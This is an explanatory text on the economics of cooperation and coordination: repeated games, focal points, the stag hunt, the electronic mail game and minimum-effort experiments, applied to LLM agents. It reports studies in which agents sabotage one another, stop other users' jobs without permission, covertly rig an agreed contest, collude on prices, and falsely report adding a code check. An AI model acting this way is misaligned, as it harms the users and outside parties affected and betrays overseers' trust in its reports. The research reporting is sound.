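People sometimes cooperate without special payments because they expect to meet again. Suppose the two robots with the shirking option face the same choice repeatedly. In each mission, they get 5 each if both go and 1 each if both shirk, and a robot that shirks while its partner goes gets 6. Each robot goes until its partner shirks, then shirks in every later mission.

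Whether the rule works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next mission. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for an impatient agent or one that may not meet its partner again. A robot that always goes gets 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ). A robot that shirks now gets 6 in this mission and 1 in each later one, or 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Going is at least as good if

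5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/5.

At δ = 0.1, going is worth 5.56 and shirking 6.11, so cooperation collapses. At δ = 0.5, going is worth 10 and shirking 7. In general, if T is the payoff from shirking while the partner goes, R the payoff when both go and P the payoff when both shirk, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A larger temptation therefore requires more patience. If shirking while a partner works brought 9 instead of 6, the robots would need a discount factor of at least ½.

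The threat is credible because a robot that expects its partner to shirk does best to shirk too. But it works only if the robots do not know which mission will be their last. If both know that they will work together exactly 100 times, they will shirk in the 100th mission because they cannot be punished later. Their behavior in the 99th mission then cannot affect the 100th, so they will shirk in the 99th too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier mission.

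Slow detection also weakens the threat. If a robot can shirk in two missions before its partner finds out, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/5, so δ must be at least 0.45. The rule also ends cooperation for good if one robot breaks down and its partner mistakes this for shirking. The robots could instead both shirk for one mission and then resume cooperating. This milder punishment deters shirking if 5 + 5δ ≥ 6 + δ, or δ ≥ ¼, so it requires only slightly more patience and lets the robots recover from an error.

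The same approach can help Holmström's team without an owner. If the two workers split their output equally, each gets 0.5 per period when both choose full effort and 0.375 when both choose ½. A worker who secretly drops from 1 to ½ gets 0.625 in that period. The partner can infer the drop in effort from the fall in output, so full effort can be sustained if δ ≥ (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.625 − 0.375), or ½. Holmström's theorem still holds for a single period, but when the work is repeated, the loss of future cooperation punishes shirking without anyone having to throw money away.

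Arya, Fellingham and Glover show in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* that when a team repeats a task, weak incentives in the contract may be enough because the team's members provide incentives for one another. In one of their examples, the best contract makes each manager's pay depend on both managers' results, even though the employer could measure their performance separately. Each manager then has a reason to watch the other and a way to punish shirking.

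Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. "Always shirk" is still an equilibrium at every discount factor, because a robot gains nothing by being the only one to work. Even patient robots therefore need to expect each other to cooperate, which is a coordination problem.

If partners change, reputation can take the place of a shared history. Suppose each robot has a new partner in every mission, and each new partner has a probability q of knowing whether the robot has shirked on a cooperative partner before. A partner that knows it has will shirk too, without harming its own reputation, and a partner that does not know will go. A robot that starts shirking then averages 6 − 5q in each later mission, so it does better to keep going if qδ ≥ 1/5. With a discount factor of 0.9, at least 22 per cent of partners must know its record. If no partner can find out, the robot does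 better to shirk, however patient it is.

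## Do artificial agents cooperate when their interests differ?

The rescue robots' interests conflict because their designer chose the payoffs that way, but real AI systems rarely have a payoff table. Most recent experiments use *LLM agents*, large language models that take actions and exchange messages to carry out a task. These agents' interests can differ for several reasons.

Agents often work for different people. If two researchers each tell an agent to run their jobs on a shared computing budget, whatever one agent uses is unavailable to the other. Some loyalty to the user is desirable. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that someone who gives an agent their banking details would not want it to donate their money indiscriminately, even to good causes.

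Instructions can also conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed, despite their identical training. Training may also cause conflict by leaving a model with a habit of sharing or of looking after itself.

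### Does self-interest describe a language model?

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend treating an AI agent the way economists treat a worker, as someone who maximises payment minus the cost of the work. They argue that agents may absorb the aims of the companies that sell them, which earn more if each task uses less computing power. As evidence, they note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became worse at complex tasks. The tool's creator attributed the decline to two changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium. This shows how a company's interests can shape an agent, but not that the agent responds to payment.

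Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that a language model has learned to predict text and has no stake in what happens, so it follows the cooperative script that the situation suggests. In their pilot, groups of four agents drew on a shared reserve for eight periods. In one version, each agent started with a balance of 50, paid costs of 20 per period and dropped out if its balance reached zero. To survive, it had to draw at least 13.75 per period on average. Depending on the model, between 22 and 32 per cent of agents drew too little and went bankrupt.

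Their restraint helped nobody, because the system granted every request in full and no agent's withdrawals affected the others. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot did not test cooperation. Its results suggest that agents may respond more to the story in their instructions than to the actual payoffs, although poor arithmetic could also have caused the bankruptcies.

Models also differ widely from one another. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games. Their scores were similar in coordination games, but in social dilemmas the rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once. A model's developer was a better predictor of its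 cooperation than its size was. However, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive versions of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive versions of Google's. Comparisons between large and small models are rough, because the largest played only against fixed strategies, and only once in each combination.

Most of the games had a known length of ten rounds, so self-interested players should at least shirk in the last one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round ten, so the assumption of self-interest describes it less well.

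Instructions and rules can override such a disposition. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, each played once. All but the oldest model, GPT-4o, almost always chose the selfish action. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's tests. Affonso's games were repeated, and the sample prompt did not tell the model to maximise its own score, so either difference could explain the change. The economist's model therefore seems to fit an agent told to pursue one party's payoff, whatever it would do without that instruction.

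### Sharing a resource

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, an early test of how LLM agents share a resource. The agents had to limit their use of a renewable resource, such as a fishery, but most models of that time exhausted it. Newer models can still overwhelm a shared system. When Anthropic gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automated requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

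Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens when users can choose how selfish their agents are. Three models wrote strategies for users who wanted a selfish agent and for users who wanted one that would benefit the group, then turned these strategies into programs. In a simulation with 512 users, users tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more.

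The programs played three games. In the public goods game, each agent either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the contributions are doubled and shared equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, heavy use reduces future supplies. The table gives the group's final result on a scale from the worst possible total (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

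| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 57% | 23% |
| **Common resource** | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, an agent that contributes one unit gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so agents in the larger group are much more tempted to keep the unit. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then earn enough for others to copy them. The agents in this simulation were anonymous and could not communicate, which made cooperation harder to sustain.

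### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied tasks closer to everyday use, in which users' requests competed for a limited resource but left room for compromise. They compared a single agent that served every user, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, usually with 20 runs of each scenario for each arrangement.

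The table shows results for two Anthropic models in three of the settings. For the computing budget and the software release, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are percentages of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the patient who lost a slot.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages |
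|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Between four and 16 researchers shared a computing budget and wanted jobs of varying importance done overnight. In one case, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Without messages, the teams achieved 7 per cent of the best value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. Even with messages, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

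Agents running OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen model stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Teams usually scored higher in runs where this happened, even though it looks selfish. Opus 5 agents never did it, yet their teams achieved less than half as much as the Opus 5 coordinator. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

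In a software release task, four agents each had to get a correction into a shared program before a deadline, but there was too little testing capacity for all four. Teams rarely put the most valuable corrections first. When a leader and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities, and the leader dropped the last correction, teams reached 97 per cent of the best possible value. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a leader.

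In the clinic, the calendar was full, so an agent could book an urgent patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient on a later day instead. In some scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, but missing information explained only some of the failures. In 80 per cent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end.

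Opus 5 teams succeeded less often with direct messages (69.5 per cent) than without them (81.0 per cent), although both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. When Paliskara and colleagues gave agents new instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5.

Groups used personal assistants to order food or book a trip together, and one person made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as teams that communicated by message. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.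 Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the rule.

These gaps are not purely cooperation problems, because replacing a team with one agent removes several possible causes of loss at once, as it does in TeamGym. The unread messages are a cognition problem. The release manager's priorities are harder to classify, because learning them gives agents both missing information and a reason to put the group's result ahead of their own user's correction.

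### Does cooperative training solve the problem?

Some of this evidence suggests that training can make conflicts milder than economic theory predicts. Opus 5 agents left other users' jobs alone, and several Claude models cooperated even when they could no longer be punished. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, agents based on every model at first assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. But 98 per cent of runs with a newer model, Mythos 5, ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

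Other evidence suggests that agents loyal to different users will have the same problem. A user who would lose by sharing can tell an agent to be selfish, and the models in *CoopEval* obeyed such instructions. Agents may also keep pursuing their own interests after agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to settle the matter with a performance contest, but in one run the agent assigned the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

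A willingness to cooperate can also harm people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices through a public list when they didn't.

The two readings apply to different parts of the problem. Training appears to reduce sabotage, but a considerate agent still has to decide whether its own user's job should give way. The Opus 5 teams did poorly with the computing budget, which shows how much a group can lose without any sabotage if nobody makes that decision well.

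### Contracts, mediators and other remedies

Tewolde and colleagues tested several remedies from game theory on the same six models. One is a *mediator*, a program that chooses for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all the agents know in advance. For the two robots with the shirking option, a mediator could send both to the site if both delegate, and keep a robot at base if it is the only one to delegate. If its partner delegates, a robot gets 5 by delegating too and 1 by shirking instead.

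Another remedy is a *contract*, which sets payments between the agents based on what they do. If a robot that shirks must pay 2 to a partner that goes, its payoff from shirking falls from 6 to 4, below the 5 it would get by going. In *CoopEval*, the models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The scores below run from 0, the payoff if everyone acts selfishly, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to models that earned more.

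| Remedy | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation with changing partners** | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these remedies can sustain full cooperation. In practice, reputation did worst, partly because models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Competition between models led to poor results in Willis and colleagues' large groups, but in *CoopEval* it favoured cooperation once the rules made cooperating profitable. However, the games in *CoopEval* had only two or three players.

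Letting agents punish free-riders may not be enough to make them cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested public goods games that allowed such punishment, and models trained to reason at length still became free-riders.

The wording and enforcement of contracts also matter. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of agents cross a board on which each needed coloured chips that the other held. Agents could promise to pay for each other's moves, but on average they broke 32 per cent of these promises when payment was due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Contracts that a computer enforced raised the joint payoff from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

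On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract and in 79 per cent with an automatic one. They did so in 46 per cent of games when the contract was written in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each turn. Both kinds of contract typically covered fewer moves than the agents needed, but agents with ordinary-language contracts were less likely to arrange the remaining moves. The experiment paired each model only with a copy of itself.

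Some remedies have only been proposed. Downes and colleagues suggest training models in situations where their interests partly conflict, and Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider other users' welfare. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen want users to pay AI companies for results. They argue that charging by the token rewards long-winded answers, while a flat subscription rewards companies for cutting quality to save money.

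In one example, a user wants a company to answer with its best model, GPT-4o, but cannot see which of three models it used. The user can check an answer's length for free, or pay for another model to judge its quality. In the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for any long answer without checking its quality. The user has short answers judged and pays $0.47 for each good one. This leaves the user 14 per cent better off than under the best contract based on length alone. The figure is calculated from benchmark data, and no company responded to these payments. The calculation also assumes that a company chooses only which model to use, and does not pad a cheap model's answers to make them count as long.

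## What can still go wrong when interests and information are shared?

Payments, facts about the sites and better reasoning cannot help the two matching robots. To predict its partner's choice, each robot must work out what the partner expects it to choose, which depends on what the partner thinks it expects. This chain of guesses never reaches a fact that favours either site.

### Focal points and conventions

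People do better than robots that flip coins. Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails. They would win a prize only if a partner they could not talk to named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads, so two people from this group would match about three times in four. The prize is the same for either side, but people usually name heads first, and each person can expect the other to think of that. Schelling called an option that stands out in this way a *focal point*.

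Focal points depend on what people have in common, so nobody can derive them from a payoff table. Crawford (1997) recalls in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that Schelling compared purely theoretical accounts of coordination to attempts to prove by logic that a joke must be funny.

An option can also stand out because people chose it last time. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social rules on this idea in *Convention* (1969). In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got the engaged tone, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back, although the opposite rule would have worked just as well.

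For Lewis, a convention like this must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### The Hi-Lo game

Even when one option is better for everybody, it is surprisingly hard to explain why everybody should choose it. In the earlier example, two robots score 10 together if both go left, 6 if both go right and 0 if they separate. Game theorists call this a *Hi-Lo game*, and nearly everyone who sees it says that both robots should go left.

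If a robot expects its partner to go left with probability p, the team's expected payoff is 10p if the robot goes left and 6(1 − p) if it goes right. Left is better if p is above 3/8, but a robot confident that its partner will go right should also go right. Assuming that each robot makes its best choice given its expectations therefore doesn't rule out expectations that lead both to go right and get 6 instead of 10.

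The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden replied that people in this position use *team reasoning*. Each person asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of choices for the group, and does their own part in it, rather than starting by predicting what the other will do. "Both left" is the best combination, so each goes left.

Team reasoning can also explain some focal points. Suppose the robots must meet at one of three equally good sites, two of them hospitals and one a school. If both follow the rule "go to a hospital", they may pick different ones and so match only half the time, but if both follow "go to the school", they always match. Choosing between these rules is a Hi-Lo game, and a team reasoner will choose the school.

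The same behaviour can also be explained without team reasoning. A robot that thinks its partner will pick at random expects 5 from going left and 3 from going right, so it goes left. A robot that expects its partner to think this way goes left too. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the two explanations against each other in *Explaining Focal Points*. One experiment supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival explanation, so people may use both. Team reasoning is also incomplete, because someone who doubts that their partner is reasoning as a team still has to predict what the partner will do.

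### The stag hunt

In a Hi-Lo game, going right is no safer than going left. Coordination is harder when the worse option is safe. In the *stag hunt*, named after an example in Rousseau, two hunters must choose their prey separately. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
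| **A hunts hare** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both hunters like the joint stag hunt best, so unlike the robots with the shirking option, neither would gain by leaving it. But if B hunts stag with probability p, A gets 4p on average by hunting stag and 3 for certain by hunting hare, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure that the partner will hunt stag should hunt hare. If both hunters are that unsure, they get 3 each instead of 4.

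"Both stag" is the *payoff-dominant* equilibrium, meaning it is better for everyone, and "both hare" is the *risk-dominant* one. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of laboratory experiments on coordination, defines risk dominance by what each player would lose by switching while the other player does not. A hunter loses 1 by switching away from "both stag" and 3 by switching away from "both hare". Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 for "both stag" and 9 for "both hare". The larger product makes "both hare" risk-dominant.

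Sharing the catch would only partly help. If the hunters always split the joint payoff, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets half of the partner's hare. This lowers the confidence needed to choose the stag from 3/4 to 3/8, but "both hare" is still an equilibrium.

In a larger group, each hunter needs more confidence in every other member. Suppose catching a stag requires every hunter in the group, and each companion independently joins in with probability 95 per cent. With five companions, the chance that all of them join is 77 per cent, so the stag is barely worth hunting. With six, the chance falls to 74 per cent, and each hunter should hunt hares instead.

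### When messages are not enough

The hunters could talk to each other. In this game, a hunter who plans to catch hares gets 3 whatever the partner does, and so has no reason to lie about that plan. Devetag and Ortmann describe a 1992 experiment with a similar game, in which the joint hunt was worth 1,000 points and the safe option 800. Without messages, players usually failed to reach the better outcome. Failure was still common when only one player could send a message, and disappeared when both could.

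But those messages always arrived. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows how much can change when messages might get lost. In a simplified version of the game, two allied generals are camped north and south of an enemy. The enemy is weak on one day in four, and only the northern general can see when. If both attack a weak enemy, each gains 4. A general who attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 6. A general who stays in camp gets 0.

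When the enemy is weak, the northern general's computer emails the southern general's. The southern computer automatically confirms receipt, the northern computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. It typically lasts for dozens of messages, yet neither general should ever attack:

1. If the southern general receives nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, so the southern general stays in camp.
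2. If the northern general sees a weak enemy but gets no confirmation, either the original message or the reply went missing. The first is slightly more likely (50.25 per cent), because a reply can go missing only if the original arrived. In that case the southern general stays in camp. Attacking therefore brings −1 on average at best, and the northern general stays in camp too.
3. If the southern general gets the first message but nothing more, either the confirmation went missing, in which case the northern general stays in camp, or the next message did. The odds are the same, so the southern general stays in camp.

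The same argument applies after every further message. Even after 50 confirmations, each general thinks it slightly more likely than not that the last message failed to arrive, in which case the other general would stay in camp. Making the network more reliable does not help, because the probability in step 2 stays above one half however rarely messages go missing.

Computer scientists knew a related puzzle, the *coordinated-attack problem*, in which the generals refuse to attack unless they are certain to attack together. No exchange of unreliable messages can give them that certainty. If any plan could, there would be one that used the fewest messages. Under that plan, the sender of the last message can't know whether it arrives, so must attack either way. Since they must attack together, the receiver must also attack even if it doesn't arrive. The plan would therefore work without the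 last message, which contradicts its using the fewest.

### Why groups manage anyway

Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that a player who had seen 17 messages would hold back. Real groups cope partly because they rarely demand certainty. Suppose the northern general sends one message and attacks, and the southern general attacks on receiving it, with no confirmations. The northern general gains 4 with probability 99 per cent and loses 6 with probability 1 per cent, an average of 3.9. The southern general, having received the message, knows that the northern general is attacking. Neither would gain by doing anything else.

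Removing the confirmations helps because silence no longer suggests that a message was lost. The generals can also coordinate with a few confirmations if they agree which message is the last. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives a general condition of this kind. People can often coordinate if everyone thinks a fact very likely, thinks it very likely that everyone else does, and so on. How likely it must be depends on the payoffs. The generals need to be only 60 per cent sure of each other, because at that point the expected gain (0.6 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 6).

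Groups can also avoid the chain of confirmations by learning things together. When someone makes an announcement in a room, everybody hears it and sees the others hearing it. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) tested how much this matters with 210 students in Auckland. In some groups, every member received a sheet recommending the choice that was best for all, and knew that the others had the same sheet. In other groups, an experimenter also read the sheet aloud. When the same people played together throughout, the recommendation solved the problem only if the experimenter read it aloud.

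This suggests that people care whether knowledge is common, not merely widespread. But reading aloud also repeats the message and makes it harder to ignore, and either could have contributed to the result.

### Seven numbers and sixteen people

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit used a version of the best-known experiment on coordination failure, from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). The game resembles Crawford's example of a meeting that cannot start until everyone is there. Everyone wants to start on time, but nobody wants to wait for the last person.

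Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a number from 1 to 7 without communicating, and then learned the lowest number in the group. Each person received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own. Each got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents. Every outcome in which all choose the same number is a Nash equilibrium, so the game has seven, and everyone earns more in those with higher numbers.

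In the first round, 31 per cent of people chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. But one cautious person makes high numbers a mistake for everyone else in the group. By the fourth of ten rounds, the lowest number had fallen to 1 in all seven groups, and it never recovered. Fixed pairs did far better at the same game, with 12 of 14 reaching the best outcome. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combined these results with those of later experiments. The table shows the lowest number in each group by the fifth round.

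| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| **3** | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| **6** | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| **8 or 9** | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| **14 to 16** | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payoffs help to explain this pattern. Moving from 1 to 2 costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else moves too, so it is worthwhile if the chance that they all will is above 50 per cent. With one partner, a person needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the partner will move, but in a group of 16, if the others choose independently, the person needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that each of them will.

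Van Huyck and colleagues also removed the cost of choosing a high number. Choices quickly moved to the best outcome, but fell back to the lowest number once the cost returned. Seeing others choose 7 when it was free evidently gave people little confidence that those others would choose it when it was risky.

Weber found that experience of coordinating in a small group can carry over to a larger one. He started with pairs, who coordinate easily, and added people a few at a time until there were 12. When newcomers could see the results of all earlier rounds, several groups kept their lowest number above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group kept it above 1 when newcomers could not see the earlier results, or when all 12 people started together. A firm that grows slowly and teaches its recruits how things are done may therefore keep a good equilibrium that it could not have reached at full size.

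Devetag and Ortmann argue that these famous failures are misleading, and that coordination failure is probably the exception both in the laboratory and outside it. In later experiments, groups did better when high numbers cost less, when the game had more rounds, or when people could change their choices in smaller steps. Competition for places can also help. In a related nine-person game, payoffs depended on the group's middle number instead of its lowest, and all six groups settled on an inefficient outcome. When 18 people had to bid for the nine places, the price rose until only the best outcome could repay it, and all eight groups reached that outcome within five rounds. Everyone could see the price, so they could infer that anyone who had paid it expected to play for the best result.

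The disagreement is partly about which experiments resemble ordinary life. Most working groups can talk, watch each other and build up a history, but van Huyck and colleagues' large groups could do little of this. Their results are better evidence of how fragile a good equilibrium is under those conditions than of how often real groups lose it.

### Words against pay

Managers who want to rescue a failing group can change what people earn or what they expect. In *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2005) compared the two approaches in experiments with students in Cleveland and Barcelona. Each "firm" had a manager and four employees, and each employee could work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. An employee lost 5 points for each hour of hard work, and everyone received a bonus for each hour put in by the employee who worked least.

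For the first ten rounds, the bonus was 6 points per hour. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours would gain 10 points if all the others did the same and lose 50 if anyone did not, so the increase was worth trying only if the employee was at least 5/6 confident that all the others would make it too. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 77 of 86 firms. In most firms, the manager then took over for 20 rounds and could raise the bonus. A bonus of 14 would have lowered the required confidence to 5/14, but zero effort by everyone was an equilibrium at every bonus the manager could choose.

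Some managers could also send messages, and in some firms the employees could write back. The table shows the average lowest effort, in hours, after managers took over.

| Messages allowed | Cleveland | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| **From manager to employees** | 15.4 | 4.9 |
| **In both directions** | 28.0 | 16.9 |

Average bonuses were similar across these groups, between 9 and about 10 points, so pay does not explain the differences. The most successful managers asked for a specific number of hours, pointed out that everyone would benefit, and told employees that they were well paid. Asking for effort was associated with a rise in the manager's profit of about 104 points, from an average of 315. Raising the bonus by one point was associated with a fall of about 22, because it cost more than the extra effort was worth. Employees' useful messages mostly gave advice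 on how to approach the others.

The managers chose their own messages, so capable managers may have written better messages and also done better for other reasons. One-way messages made little difference in Barcelona, though only seven firms there could use them. In firms stuck at zero, raising the bonus still slightly increased the manager's profit. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit found that when group members changed every round, a recommendation was not enough even when read aloud, and only a bonus solved the problem. People may need a history with each other before they will act on an announcement.

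### Language models as partners

In an early test of language models, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play short repeated games (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025). The models did well in games where looking after their own interests paid off, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but worse in games that required coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. In one coordination game, both players gained by making the same choice, but each preferred a different one. Taking turns is a simple solution, but GPT-4 failed to alternate even when its partner did.

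Those models are now several generations old, and the much newer ones Affonso tested differed little from one another in coordination games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour in game experiments. But a model that copied people closely would also copy the failures of large groups, so this is not quite evidence of good coordination.

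Shared work is a harder test than a game with two options. In *CooperBench*, published in January 2026, two agents each add a feature to the same program. Each sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, but they can exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merge the changes and test both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 per cent of 652 tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

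Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between edits to the same lines, but did not significantly increase success. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicting edits 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for pairs that didn't. But agreeing on who edits which lines does not make the edits compatible. One pair divided the lines successfully but still failed because the agents never discussed what values their code should use.

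The researchers read 50 failed attempts closely and sorted the causes into three groups:

- **Expectations (42 per cent).** An agent told its partner what it was doing, but the partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitments (32 per cent).** An agent did not do what it had promised. In one case it reported that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing from the merged program.
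- **Communication (26 per cent).** An agent failed to pass on its plans or to answer a question. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no reply.

*CooperBench* describes all of these as coordination failures, using the term broadly. The unanswered question also fits the narrow sense well, because either approach might have worked if both agents had used it. When an agent reads its partner's plan and ignores it, the failure is closer to a cognition problem, because the agent has the information but fails to process it. The broken promises resemble a cooperation problem, except that the agents gained nothing by breaking them. As with TeamGym, comparing teams with single agents cannot separate these causes.

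The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training may contribute to the failures of expectation. Models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, which is sensible with a stranger but unhelpful with a partner whose work they cannot see.

Later results indicate that how the work is organised matters as well as the model. *Relic* (September 2026) describes a system for organising teams of agents. On a subset of 47 *CooperBench* tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a *Relic* pair 28. Ordinary pairs still did worse than single agents with this newer model, but better organisation closed the gap. On 469 tasks, *Relic* pairs with no leader succeeded 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.4 per cent for the best earlier team with a leader and 59.1 per cent for the best earlier pair of equals.

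### Ways to make choices fit

One of the simplest remedies is to let agents move in turn. Suppose hunter A sets off first and B can see where A went. If A went after the stag, B gets 4 by joining and 3 by catching a hare, so B joins. A can work this out in advance, so A hunts the stag. A no longer has to guess what B expects, but still has to judge whether B will see the move and respond sensibly. Taking turns is slower, though, and it works only if the later agent can observe the earlier one's choice. The agents in *CooperBench* worked simultaneously on separate copies, so they had to rely on each other's reports.

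A leader can help agents that must act at the same time by picking one of the equilibria and announcing it so that everyone knows the others have heard. Nobody has to enforce the choice, but each agent must believe that the others will follow it, which is harder in a large group. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), Weber, Camerer and colleagues had one member of each group read out a statement encouraging the others to choose high numbers in a minimum-effort game. The statement worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

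Roles are useful when agents must do different things. If two sites each need one robot, the rule "always go left" would send both robots to the same site. The robots need some difference between them that both can see, such as their serial numbers, and a rule that assigns a site to each number. The rule that Lewis's telephone users follow works this way, because "caller" and "called" are roles that both people already know. A few of the successful pairs in *CooperBench* divided the work without being told to. They named exact ranges of lines, and both agents confirmed the division before starting.

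Software can also enforce such a division. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a system in which programming agents declare their intended changes and the system checks whether those changes are compatible. The paper presents a design and leaves the main test, on 30 pairs of *CooperBench* features, to a later study.

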